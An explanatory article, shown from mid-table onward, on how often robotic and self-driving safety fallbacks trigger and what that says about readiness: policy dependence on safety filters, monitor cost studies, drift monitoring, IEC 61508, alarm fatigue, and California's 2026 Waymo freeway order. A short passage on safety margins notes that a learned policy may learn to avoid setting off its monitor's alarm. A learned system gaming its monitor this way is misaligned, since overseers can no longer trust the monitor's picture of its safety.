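| 2D docking | With the layer | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | With the layer and a penalty for triggering it | 73% | 46% |
| 2D docking | Without the layer, but with a penalty for violations | 91% | 93% |
| 2D docking | Without the layer or a penalty | 73% | 27% |
| 3D docking | With the layer | 50% | 44% |
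| 3D docking | With the layer and a penalty for triggering it | 89% | 92% |

The researchers concluded that policies sometimes become dependent on the layer and that a penalty for triggering it makes this less likely. Whether a policy became dependent also varied with the random seed. Even the pendulum policies could become dependent. When the training data recorded the fallback's actions as if the policy had chosen them, PPO's policies kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the layer on but for an average of only 65 with it off.

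Policies trained with the layer fell from 92% to 34%, but those trained without the layer or a penalty also fell, from 73% to 27%. Much of the first drop may therefore come from the layer's ability to compensate for any unsafe policy, rather than from dependence caused by training with it.

Success rates can also understate the dependence. Penalised 2D docking policies succeeded on 93% of flights with one of the adjusting layers on and 80% with it off, but without the layer they broke a limit on about 153 steps per flight.

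When the monitor stayed the same, the intervention count did separate good policies from bad ones. In the 2D docking rows of the table, policies trained without the layer but with a penalty for violations triggered it on 0.6 steps per flight, while the other three groups triggered it on 108 to 191. The count did not rank those three groups by safety, since they all broke limits on about 144 to 148 steps per flight with the layer off.

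### What later experiments add

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence that training with a safety filter can make a policy dependent on it. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random environments. A policy trained with the filter succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without a filter or a safety reward succeeded in 51.4% with no filter, so training with the filter left the robot worse at avoiding obstacles on its own.

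The researchers largely fixed this by adding a reward term that penalised unsafe proposals and the corrections they required. The new policy succeeded in 99.0% of environments with the filter and 92.7% without it. The reward term probably accounts for most of the improvement, because a policy trained with it but without the filter reached 91.9%. Filtering during training made a clearer difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. Without a filter at deployment, the success rate was then 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward term alone.

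The repair was incomplete, since removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. *HULK* (2026) used a similar method to train a humanoid robot and removed the filter at deployment. According to the paper, the resulting policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical safety guarantee.

Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always stays on. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game in which a robot lost the match if it fell, caused a collision or stepped out of bounds. Policies trained and run with the filter won 76.5% of their simulated matches.

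The researchers also added the filter to policies that had trained without it. This raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed well below 76.5%. These policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. Frequent triggers may therefore mean that a policy and a filter don't suit each other, even if each works well in another combination.

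*FAITH* (2026) found a similar effect. When the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter, its task score fell because it did not adapt to the filter, and safety got slightly worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter does not have to reduce a policy's eventual performance, as long as the filter is permissive enough. So reliance on a fallback is mainly a concern when the fallback might fail, or when someone plans to remove or replace it.

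### RESCUE: was the alarm worth acting on?

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on, because it may come too late or the response may do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for simulated robots handling objects. The primary policies were OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a set of tasks with added disturbances such as sensor noise.

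A simulator makes it possible to go back to the same moment and try different responses. The method works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task while the simulator saves its complete state every 8 or 10 steps.
2. The researchers restore a saved state and let the policy continue. They add small random errors to the arm's movements and repeat the run four times, or 16 times if the result is close.
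3. From the same state, they also try a scripted recovery. The arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it was gripping, and backs away before the policy resumes.
4. They estimate each response's chance of success from these runs. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate is at least 50%.
5. They calculate the cost of stopping and starting again from the lengths of the original runs.

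In total, the researchers ran 1,562 original attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts from saved states. They also replayed 3,000 saved states to check that the restored simulation matched the original, and it did every time. In a separate check, they found that some restarts had given the policy the wrong sensor data, so they corrected the error and repeated those runs.

Whether the robot could still succeed depended on whether it continued with its policy or switched to a scripted recovery. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. In 14 of these failures, there was a state from which the robot could still succeed by continuing, and in 33 there was one from which it could succeed using the script. For π0.5, the count was 25 of 55 failures with either response. When the researchers deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script made things worse, reducing the number of recoverable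 failures from 50 of 51 to 43 in one test.

They then tested four types of monitor, setting each threshold so that about 5% of successful attempts in a validation set raised a false alarm. The table shows how much stopping and resetting at each alarm adds to the cost per completed task, compared with never intervening. A reset counts as one unit, and the time spent on a typical successful attempt counts as 0.1 units.

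| Monitor | What it measures | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | How long the robot's hand has barely moved | +0.084 | +0.085 |
| Action jerk | How abruptly the commands change | +0.056 | +0.070 |
| Sampling disagreement | How much eight proposed actions differ | Not tested | +0.024 |
| Neural failure detector | Patterns in the policy's internal activity | +0.499 | Not tested |

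The +0.085 comes from applying the paper's cost formula to its published inputs. No monitor was shown to beat never intervening on these two main conditions.

The steps-since-progress monitor shows why. In 1,000 attempts, OpenVLA-OFT would fail about 137 times, and the monitor would catch about 121 of those failures. It raises the alarm at step 133 on average, whereas a failing attempt would otherwise run to the time limit at step 220. Each early stop therefore saves about 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, so the 121 stops save about 11 resets in total.

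The monitor also stops about 63 attempts that would have succeeded. Each false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt, for a total of 78. The break-even false-alarm rate is:

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, and *d* is the share of failures that the monitor catches. The result is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%, while the monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Even if a detector identified every failure at the first step, false alarms would be tolerable on only about 2% to 3% of successful attempts.

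Across all the test conditions, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing. On the cost measure, they did better than never intervening in none of 15. One reason for the difference is that all the failures were timeouts, so they lasted longer than the successes. A score based only on an attempt's length could separate the two perfectly without detecting anything wrong with the robot.

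The researchers also tried more favourable set-ups. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still showed no benefit on the two main conditions. When they chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight set-ups produced no alarms in the final test.

Monitors looked more useful when the policy was worse. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the neural detector did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest gain was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of attempts failed. This advantage did not hold in the 15 comparisons above, which used wider intervals to allow for similarities between tasks.

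RESCUE's result applies to failures that only waste time, because none of the failures in the simulation damaged anything. The researchers also chose the costs instead of measuring them in a factory. If each failure also caused damage worth five resets, and every correct alarm came in time to prevent it, the same formula would give a break-even false-alarm rate of about 35%. The steps-since-progress monitor would then be well worth using.

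### Reading a rate step by step

Suppose a warehouse's robots triggered their fallbacks 200 times in 10,000 hours in spring and 360 times in 10,000 hours in autumn, after a software update. The manager wants to know whether the update made the robots worse.

The first step is to compare the two periods using the same monitor and the same mix of work. The engineers run the logs from both periods through one version of the monitor at one threshold. Then they calculate separate rates for busy and quiet aisles:

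| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in busy aisles | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Triggers per 1,000 busy hours | 50 | 60 |
| Hours in quiet aisles | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Triggers per 1,000 quiet hours | 10 | 12 |
| **All triggers** | **200** | **360** |

With spring's mix of aisles, the autumn rates would have produced 240 triggers. The increase is therefore 20% after adjusting for the mix of aisles, compared with 80% before. This step is easy if the company has kept its raw sensor data and recorded hours by type of aisle, but may be impossible if it hasn't.

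The comparison can still mislead if the categories are too broad. For example, the aisles classed as busy may have been busier in autumn. An old log also can't show how the robot would have moved after a trigger that only the new monitor would have raised. New brakes or sensors can undermine the comparison just as a code change can, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

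Next, reviewers sort the triggers by cause. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 360 autumn triggers would take 60 hours. They might find that the robot's own actions caused 90, people stepping into its path caused 120, and the other 150 were nuisance triggers. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would take less than 17 hours but give a less precise result. If the robot's actions caused 25 of those 100, the 95% interval for the true share would be roughly 18% to 34%.

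Reviewers can also disagree about what caused a trigger. A better policy might have slowed down before a person stepped out, so some of the 120 triggers could be partly due to the robot's policy. Knowing that the fallback acted may make a situation look more dangerous to reviewers than it was, so it helps to hide this from them where possible.

Engineers can then use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the fallback. They recreate the moments before each trigger, switch the fallback off and run the scene many times. This step usually takes the most work. RESCUE needed about 82 restarts per original attempt, even though its robots were already in a simulator. A warehouse operator would also have to model its aisles and how people move in them.

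The simulated people may be the weakest part of the replays, because a real worker might jump out of the way. The replays also run the policy without its fallback, so if the policy learned to rely on the fallback, the results may look alarming even though the complete system is safe. Engineers should therefore also run the same scenes with the fallback on.

Reviewers also need to sample periods without triggers, because none of these steps can find demands that the monitor missed. If the monitor misses one demand per 1,000 hours, a random sample of 300 hours has a 74% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need about 3,000 hours for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

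Reviewers can save work by running a slower, more sensitive monitor over the stored data and checking only what it flags. This works poorly if it has the same blind spots as the deployed monitor, such as a corner that no camera covers. Also checking a small random sample, injury reports and complaints can help catch some of what both monitors miss.

The last step is to track safety margins, such as the closest distance to a person on each trip. Suppose the fallback acts at 1 metre. If the share of trips that come within 1.2 metres rises from 5% to 15%, the robots are operating closer to the limit, even if the trigger count hasn't changed. Margins also give engineers far more data than rare triggers do. The main drawback is that the measurements have to be stored and checked.

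A smaller margin isn't always more dangerous, because a robot with better brakes can safely pass closer to people. Margins can also look larger than they are if the sensor that measures them misses people. A cluster of trips with margins just outside the trigger distance may mean the policy has learned to avoid setting off the alarm.

### Monitoring for drift

Engineers can also test continuously whether the assumptions behind a safety margin still hold. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for systems with a barrier certificate, a function *B* that gives each state a risk value, with all unsafe states at 1 or above. If the certificate is valid, *B* does not rise on average from one step to the next.

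The monitor starts each episode with an evidence score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in *B* and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. Random ups and downs tend to cancel out, while a steady rise makes the score grow quickly. If the certificate is valid, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α during an episode is at most α. A 5% limit on false alarms means a threshold of 20.

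For example, suppose *B* rises by 0.02 at every step and λ stays at 5. The score grows by 10% per step and passes 20 after 32 steps, when *B* has risen by 0.64.

An alarm means the certificate no longer fits the observed behaviour, perhaps because the floor has become slippery or the robot is carrying heavier loads. It does not predict an accident. In a test on a robot policy, the researchers used the alarm to trigger a fallback, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The extra computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

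The limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, so a fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day could have up to 50 false alarms a day on average. Lowering α to 0.1% would cut this limit to one, but the score would have to reach 1,000 to trigger an alarm. In the example, that would take 73 steps, during which *B* would rise by 1.46, so the robot might already be in an unsafe state when the alarm came.

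## Whether frequent triggering should block deployment

A company or regulator that sees a high trigger rate has to decide whether to let the system operate anyway. The argument for blocking it is that no fallback works every time, so if a system triggers its fallback often, the fallback will eventually fail. Frequent triggering also suggests that the primary policy isn't ready. If it keeps encountering situations its engineers didn't expect, they may not have tested the fallback in those situations either.

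The argument against blocking deployment is that cautious systems also trigger often, and penalizing them for it gives engineers a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. In March 2018, an Uber test car whose safety driver was looking at a phone killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms and had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second while it checked a hazard, and that delay began only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

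Frequent demands also make it quicker to estimate how reliable the fallback is. By the rule of three, about 300 demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails no more than 1% of the time. A car with one demand per 1,000 hours would take 300,000 hours to reach 300 demands, while a car with 20 per 1,000 hours would take 15,000. Staging demands on a test track is a much safer way to get this evidence, provided they resemble the real ones.

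Blocking a system can also do harm if the alternative is worse. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim is weaker evidence about freeways, because most of the miles behind it were probably on surface streets.

### One formula for both arguments

Both arguments can be tested with the same formula:

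Expected harm per hour = *D* × *q* × *L* + *R* × *c*

- *D* is the demand rate, or how many times per hour the system needs its fallback.
- *q* is the chance that the fallback fails to prevent harm on such an occasion, including when the monitor misses the demand.
- *L* is the average harm when that happens.
- *R* is the trigger rate per hour.
- *c* is the average harm that a trigger itself does, for example when a sudden stop causes a rear-end crash.

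If a car needs its fallback once per 1,000 hours and the fallback fails 1% of the time, the car will have one unprotected event per 100,000 hours on average. A single car driving 4,000 hours a year would average one every 25 years, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars would average about 40 a year.

Whether 40 is too many depends on how bad the events are. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. With one unprotected event per 100,000 hours, a fleet could meet that limit only if no more than 1% of those events killed someone. Any deaths caused by the triggers themselves would lower that percentage.

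The next table compares three invented cars. One unit of harm is the harm of an average unprotected event.

| | Cautious car | Quiet car | Unready car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Triggers per 1,000 hours | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that the fallback fails | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Harm per 100,000 hours if each trigger does 0.0001 units | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Harm per 100,000 hours if each trigger does 0.005 units | 10.1 | 5.5 | 12.0 |

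When triggers are almost harmless, the unready car does about seven times as much harm as the cautious one, although both trigger equally often. A regulator who blocked every car with more than ten triggers per 1,000 hours would reject both and approve the quiet car, which does the most harm of the three.

If each trigger does 50 times as much harm, perhaps because the car stops in a fast lane, the quiet car becomes the safest of the three. The cautious car's frequent triggers are then a good reason not to deploy it until its engineers make the stops safer or less frequent.

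The consequences of a trigger therefore matter as much as the number of triggers, which is why a language-model service can tolerate far more nuisance triggers than a drone that cuts its own power in mid-air.

### Low-demand and high-demand functions

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies safety functions, including fallbacks, by how often the system needs them. A function is low-demand if the system needs it no more than once a year, and high-demand if the system needs it more often. A third mode, continuous, covers functions that keep the system safe as part of normal operation. A car that needs its fallback once per 1,000 hours and drives 4,000 hours a year would need it about four times a year, so the fallback would be a high-demand function.

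The standard rates safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with a different measure for each mode:

| Level | Low demand: average chance of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
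| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The measures differ because a broken part may go unnoticed until someone tests it or the system needs it. Suppose a brake valve in a car's fallback system breaks once per 100,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 2,000 hours. A fault will go unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average, so the valve is broken about 1% of the time. If demands are rare, multiplying the demand rate by 1% gives a good estimate of how often the car will need the valve while it is broken. Testing twice as often would halve that estimate.

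With frequent demands, the multiplication gives much too high a failure rate. At 20 demands per 1,000 hours, it would give one failure every 5,000 hours, although the valve breaks only once per 100,000 hours. The first demand after the valve breaks would reveal the fault. If the company then repairs the car before using it again, there will be at most about one failure per 100,000 hours. More frequent tests would hardly lower that rate, because a demand will usually reveal the fault before a mechanic finds it, so the company would need a more reliable valve.

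This upper limit applies to broken parts but not to a monitor that fails to recognise certain situations. If a car's software can't recognise a lane closed with cones, no part has broken, but the software may fail at every such lane until engineers change it. Ten times as many closed lanes would then mean about ten times as many failures. Many failures in self-driving cars are of this type, so frequent demands are more worrying in these cars than the standard's treatment of hardware might suggest.

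### Why the failure chance is not constant

Engineers often add a second fallback in case the first fails. If each fails on 1% of demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.01%. The beta-factor model in IEC 61508 corrects this estimate by assuming that a share β of failures affects both fallbacks at once. If β is 10%, both fail on about 0.11% of demands, or 11 times as often. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause, so a third copy of the same fallback would add little. A fallback with a different sensor or different software would help more.

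The chance of failure also changes when the fallback is a person. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its rare double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. A safety driver whose car almost never makes a mistake has a similar job. As the driving software improves, the driver may become less attentive, which would cancel part of the benefit. If demands fall from one per 100 hours to one per 1,000 but the driver's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, unprotected events fall by half instead of by 90%.

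When alarms are very frequent, people learn to ignore them. *Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) cites research in which 72% to 99% of hospital alarms were false. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Some people disable the monitor, as factory workers do when they bypass machine guards.

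If people responded to systems A and B in this way, A would lose most of its advantage. The two systems had almost the same trigger rate, but A met a tenth as many demands as B. Only 9% of A's alarms were correct, so people would respond to 9% of them and ignore about 90 of its 99 correct alarms per million situations. They would respond to 91% of B's alarms, but B had 990 correct ones, so they would also ignore about 90. Real people probably wouldn't match the percentages so exactly, and the problem doesn't arise if the fallback acts without waiting for anyone to respond.

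A fallback that relies on staff can also fail when too many vehicles need help at once. If a fleet of 2,000 cars each sent one request every ten hours, ten agents who took a minute per answer would receive 200 requests an hour and could handle 600. But if a flood stopped 300 cars at the same moment, the last car would wait half an hour, even though the average workload for the day would look low. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 delayed answers to Waymo's cars in much the same way.

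Even a few stopped vehicles can cause a problem if a crew has to come out to clear them. In April 2024, seven Waymo cars returning to their depot in San Francisco met a road closure, pulled away from it and stopped, blocking other drivers. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the only way around was the freeway, which the cars could not use without a human driver. Stopping may have been sensible for each car on its own, but all seven stopped for the same reason. Waymo sent a roadside team, and clearing the road took up to 30 minutes.

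Before deployment, a company can test whether its staff could handle the largest group of vehicles that one cause might stop. If *N* vehicles need help at once, each answer takes *t* minutes and *k* agents are free, the last vehicle waits about *N* × *t* / *k* minutes. Ten agents giving one-minute answers can therefore help at most 20 vehicles within two minutes. To help 300 vehicles in that time, the company would need 150 agents. It could also send fewer vehicles to the same area or make sure they can leave the road without help.

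### When the fallback causes the harm

Automatic emergency braking is a fallback that can cause rear-end crashes when it triggers. It brakes when a driver seems about to hit something, but it may also react to a shadow, a bridge or a metal plate in the road.

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after receiving 278 complaints that they braked with nothing in the way. Six of the complaints, about 2%, described collisions with minor injuries. Drivers who crash are far more likely to complain than drivers who are only startled, so this isn't the share of nuisance triggers that caused a collision. The complaints covered about one car in 6,200, but they don't give a trigger rate.

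A software update can cause many nuisance triggers at once. In October 2021 Tesla sent some owners a test version of Full Self-Driving in which a communication error between two chips could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla responded within hours, partly by switching off automatic emergency braking in the affected cars. It later recalled almost 12,000 cars and said it knew of no crashes. Switching off the fallback stopped the nuisance triggers but also removed its protection in a real emergency, so it made sense only as a short-term measure.

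Despite these problems, automatic braking prevents many crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund, found that cars with the system had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it. Banning it because of nuisance triggers would probably increase total harm. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking instead includes tests for false braking, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests measure nuisance triggers directly, but only in those two situations.

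### What regulators count and limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a trigger rate to decide how closely to supervise a nuclear plant. The trigger is a scram, in which operators or automatic systems quickly insert control rods to stop the chain reaction when something goes wrong. The NRC counts unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters and converts the count to a rate per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, roughly a year.

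A plant with more than three scrams per 7,000 hours gets an extra inspection, and the NRC's response gets stronger above six and again above 25. A reactor that runs for 8,000 hours crosses the first threshold with its fourth scram, which raises its rate from 2.6 to 3.5 per 7,000 hours.

Chance alone can push a reactor over that threshold. A reactor that averages two scrams per 8,000 hours has about a 14% chance of four or more in any such period. An inspection is a reasonable response to such weak evidence because inspectors can find out whether the plant has a problem, while an automatic shutdown order would shut down some plants that had only been unlucky. The count includes manual scrams, so an operator could in principle hesitate to stop the reactor in order to keep the count down. The NRC has a separate indicator for scrams with complications, such as the failure of other equipment,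 which is closer to measuring whether the fallback worked.

The main rules for automated cars in Europe focus on what the fallback does and don't limit how often it acts. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. The system must also log requests, emergency manoeuvres and stops, so the data for a trigger rate exist, though the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish one.

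Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car can ask a person to take over, it must also be able to deal safely with a lack of response, so the person's inattention alone is no longer enough to cause a crash.

California relies more on staged testing. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious failure show only that such failures happen less than about once per 16,700 miles. The company must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

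Two of California's new rules partly test a company's capacity to respond. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of being told about it. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, instead of suspending the whole permit. If staff can handle only 20 stopped cars at once, for example, a smaller fleet may be enough.

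### California's freeway order

In November 2026, the DMV limited where Waymo's driverless cars could drive, barring them from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered closed lanes. The first part of the timeline below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed. The later counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the software update of 6 November.

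| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins returning to freeways |
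| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | The DMV's order takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 cars, without a final remedy |

Waymo tried three times to fix the problem, and more entries followed each attempt. The DMV cited this as a reason for the order, saying the latest incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

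The date of one incident in the order is unclear. Kelety reports that a DMV spokesperson said three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The three entries into closed lanes in Waymo's recall happened on 9 November. These could be two separate groups of cars, or one group reported with two dates. In either case, three cars entered closed lanes after the 6 November update.

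The order also cites an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where police were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car trying to pass them. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter, and so in effect acted as the fallback.

Neither the DMV nor Waymo said in their statements about the order whether any of the cars' own fallbacks acted. Waymo said only that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its report on the April and May entries also leaves this unclear, but gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which suggests a missed demand. Others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so a response to one danger may have led them into another.

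A passenger's account also suggests that no stop was triggered, at least at first, in one of the May incidents. The passenger said the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). One passenger's memory is limited evidence, but it fits Waymo's description of cars driving "at speed" in the work zones.

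Under Waymo's June remedy, cars were to slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one. If these changes worked as intended, they would have made the cars safer while raising the trigger rate. A regulator who judged Waymo by its trigger rate alone would have counted them against the company.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The monitor detected the danger, but the response was too weak. NHTSA notes in its acknowledgement of the recall that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

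The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the June software reduced the rate of entries into closed lanes. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn. The spring entries were also clustered, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If each day counts as one incident, Kegler's correction gives a factor of about 5.8, so the 13 entries are only about as informative as two independent ones.

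The DMV didn't need a precise rate to act, because workers were on foot in some of the closed lanes, where an unprotected event could kill several people. A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and stopping in a fast lane is more dangerous than stopping on a quiet street. Both *L* and *c* are therefore higher on freeways, which is a good reason to judge freeways separately from other roads.

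The order still lets Waymo carry passengers on surface streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV took a similar approach with Cruise in 2023, allowing its cars to operate only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet.

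### A checklist for deployment

The formula and these cases lead to six questions. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system should answer them separately for each type of road, site or use, because a system may be ready for one and not another.

| Question | Release | Restricted release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is expected harm below the limit, even with cautious estimates? | Yes, in all planned conditions | Only in some conditions | No |
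| Has the fallback handled enough real or staged demands? | Yes, including difficult ones | Only in some conditions | No, or the results are unknown |
| Can the fallback act without creating a serious new danger? | Yes | Only at low speed or at certain sites | No |
| Can the fallback handle the largest group of triggers with a shared cause? | Yes | Only with a smaller fleet or more staff | No, even with a small fleet |
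| Do people respond in time during unannounced tests, if the fallback depends on them? | Yes | Only with extra staff or shorter shifts | No |
| Have missed demands stopped since the last fix? | Yes, over enough operation to tell | They continue only in conditions that the operator can avoid | They continue, and the operator can't avoid the conditions |

The least favourable answer decides the outcome. The table has no row for the trigger rate, because a high rate can result from either caution or danger. A sudden rise or fall in the rate is still a good reason to go through the questions again.

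An operator that can't tell demands from nuisance triggers can't answer the first question. It should keep a safety driver in the car, or another independent safeguard, while reviewers examine a sample of triggers. Answering the second question for a system that could do severe harm may require far more than 300 demands without a failure.

Waymo's freeway service fails the last question because its cars kept entering closed lanes after three fixes. Closures can appear without warning, so Waymo couldn't reliably route around them. Applying the checklist would therefore delay driverless freeway service but could still allow rides on surface streets, which is close to what the DMV decided.

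In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo software update from late 2025 had failed to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). School buses run at fairly predictable times, so one possible restriction is to keep driverless cars off their routes at those times until Waymo can show that the violations have stopped.
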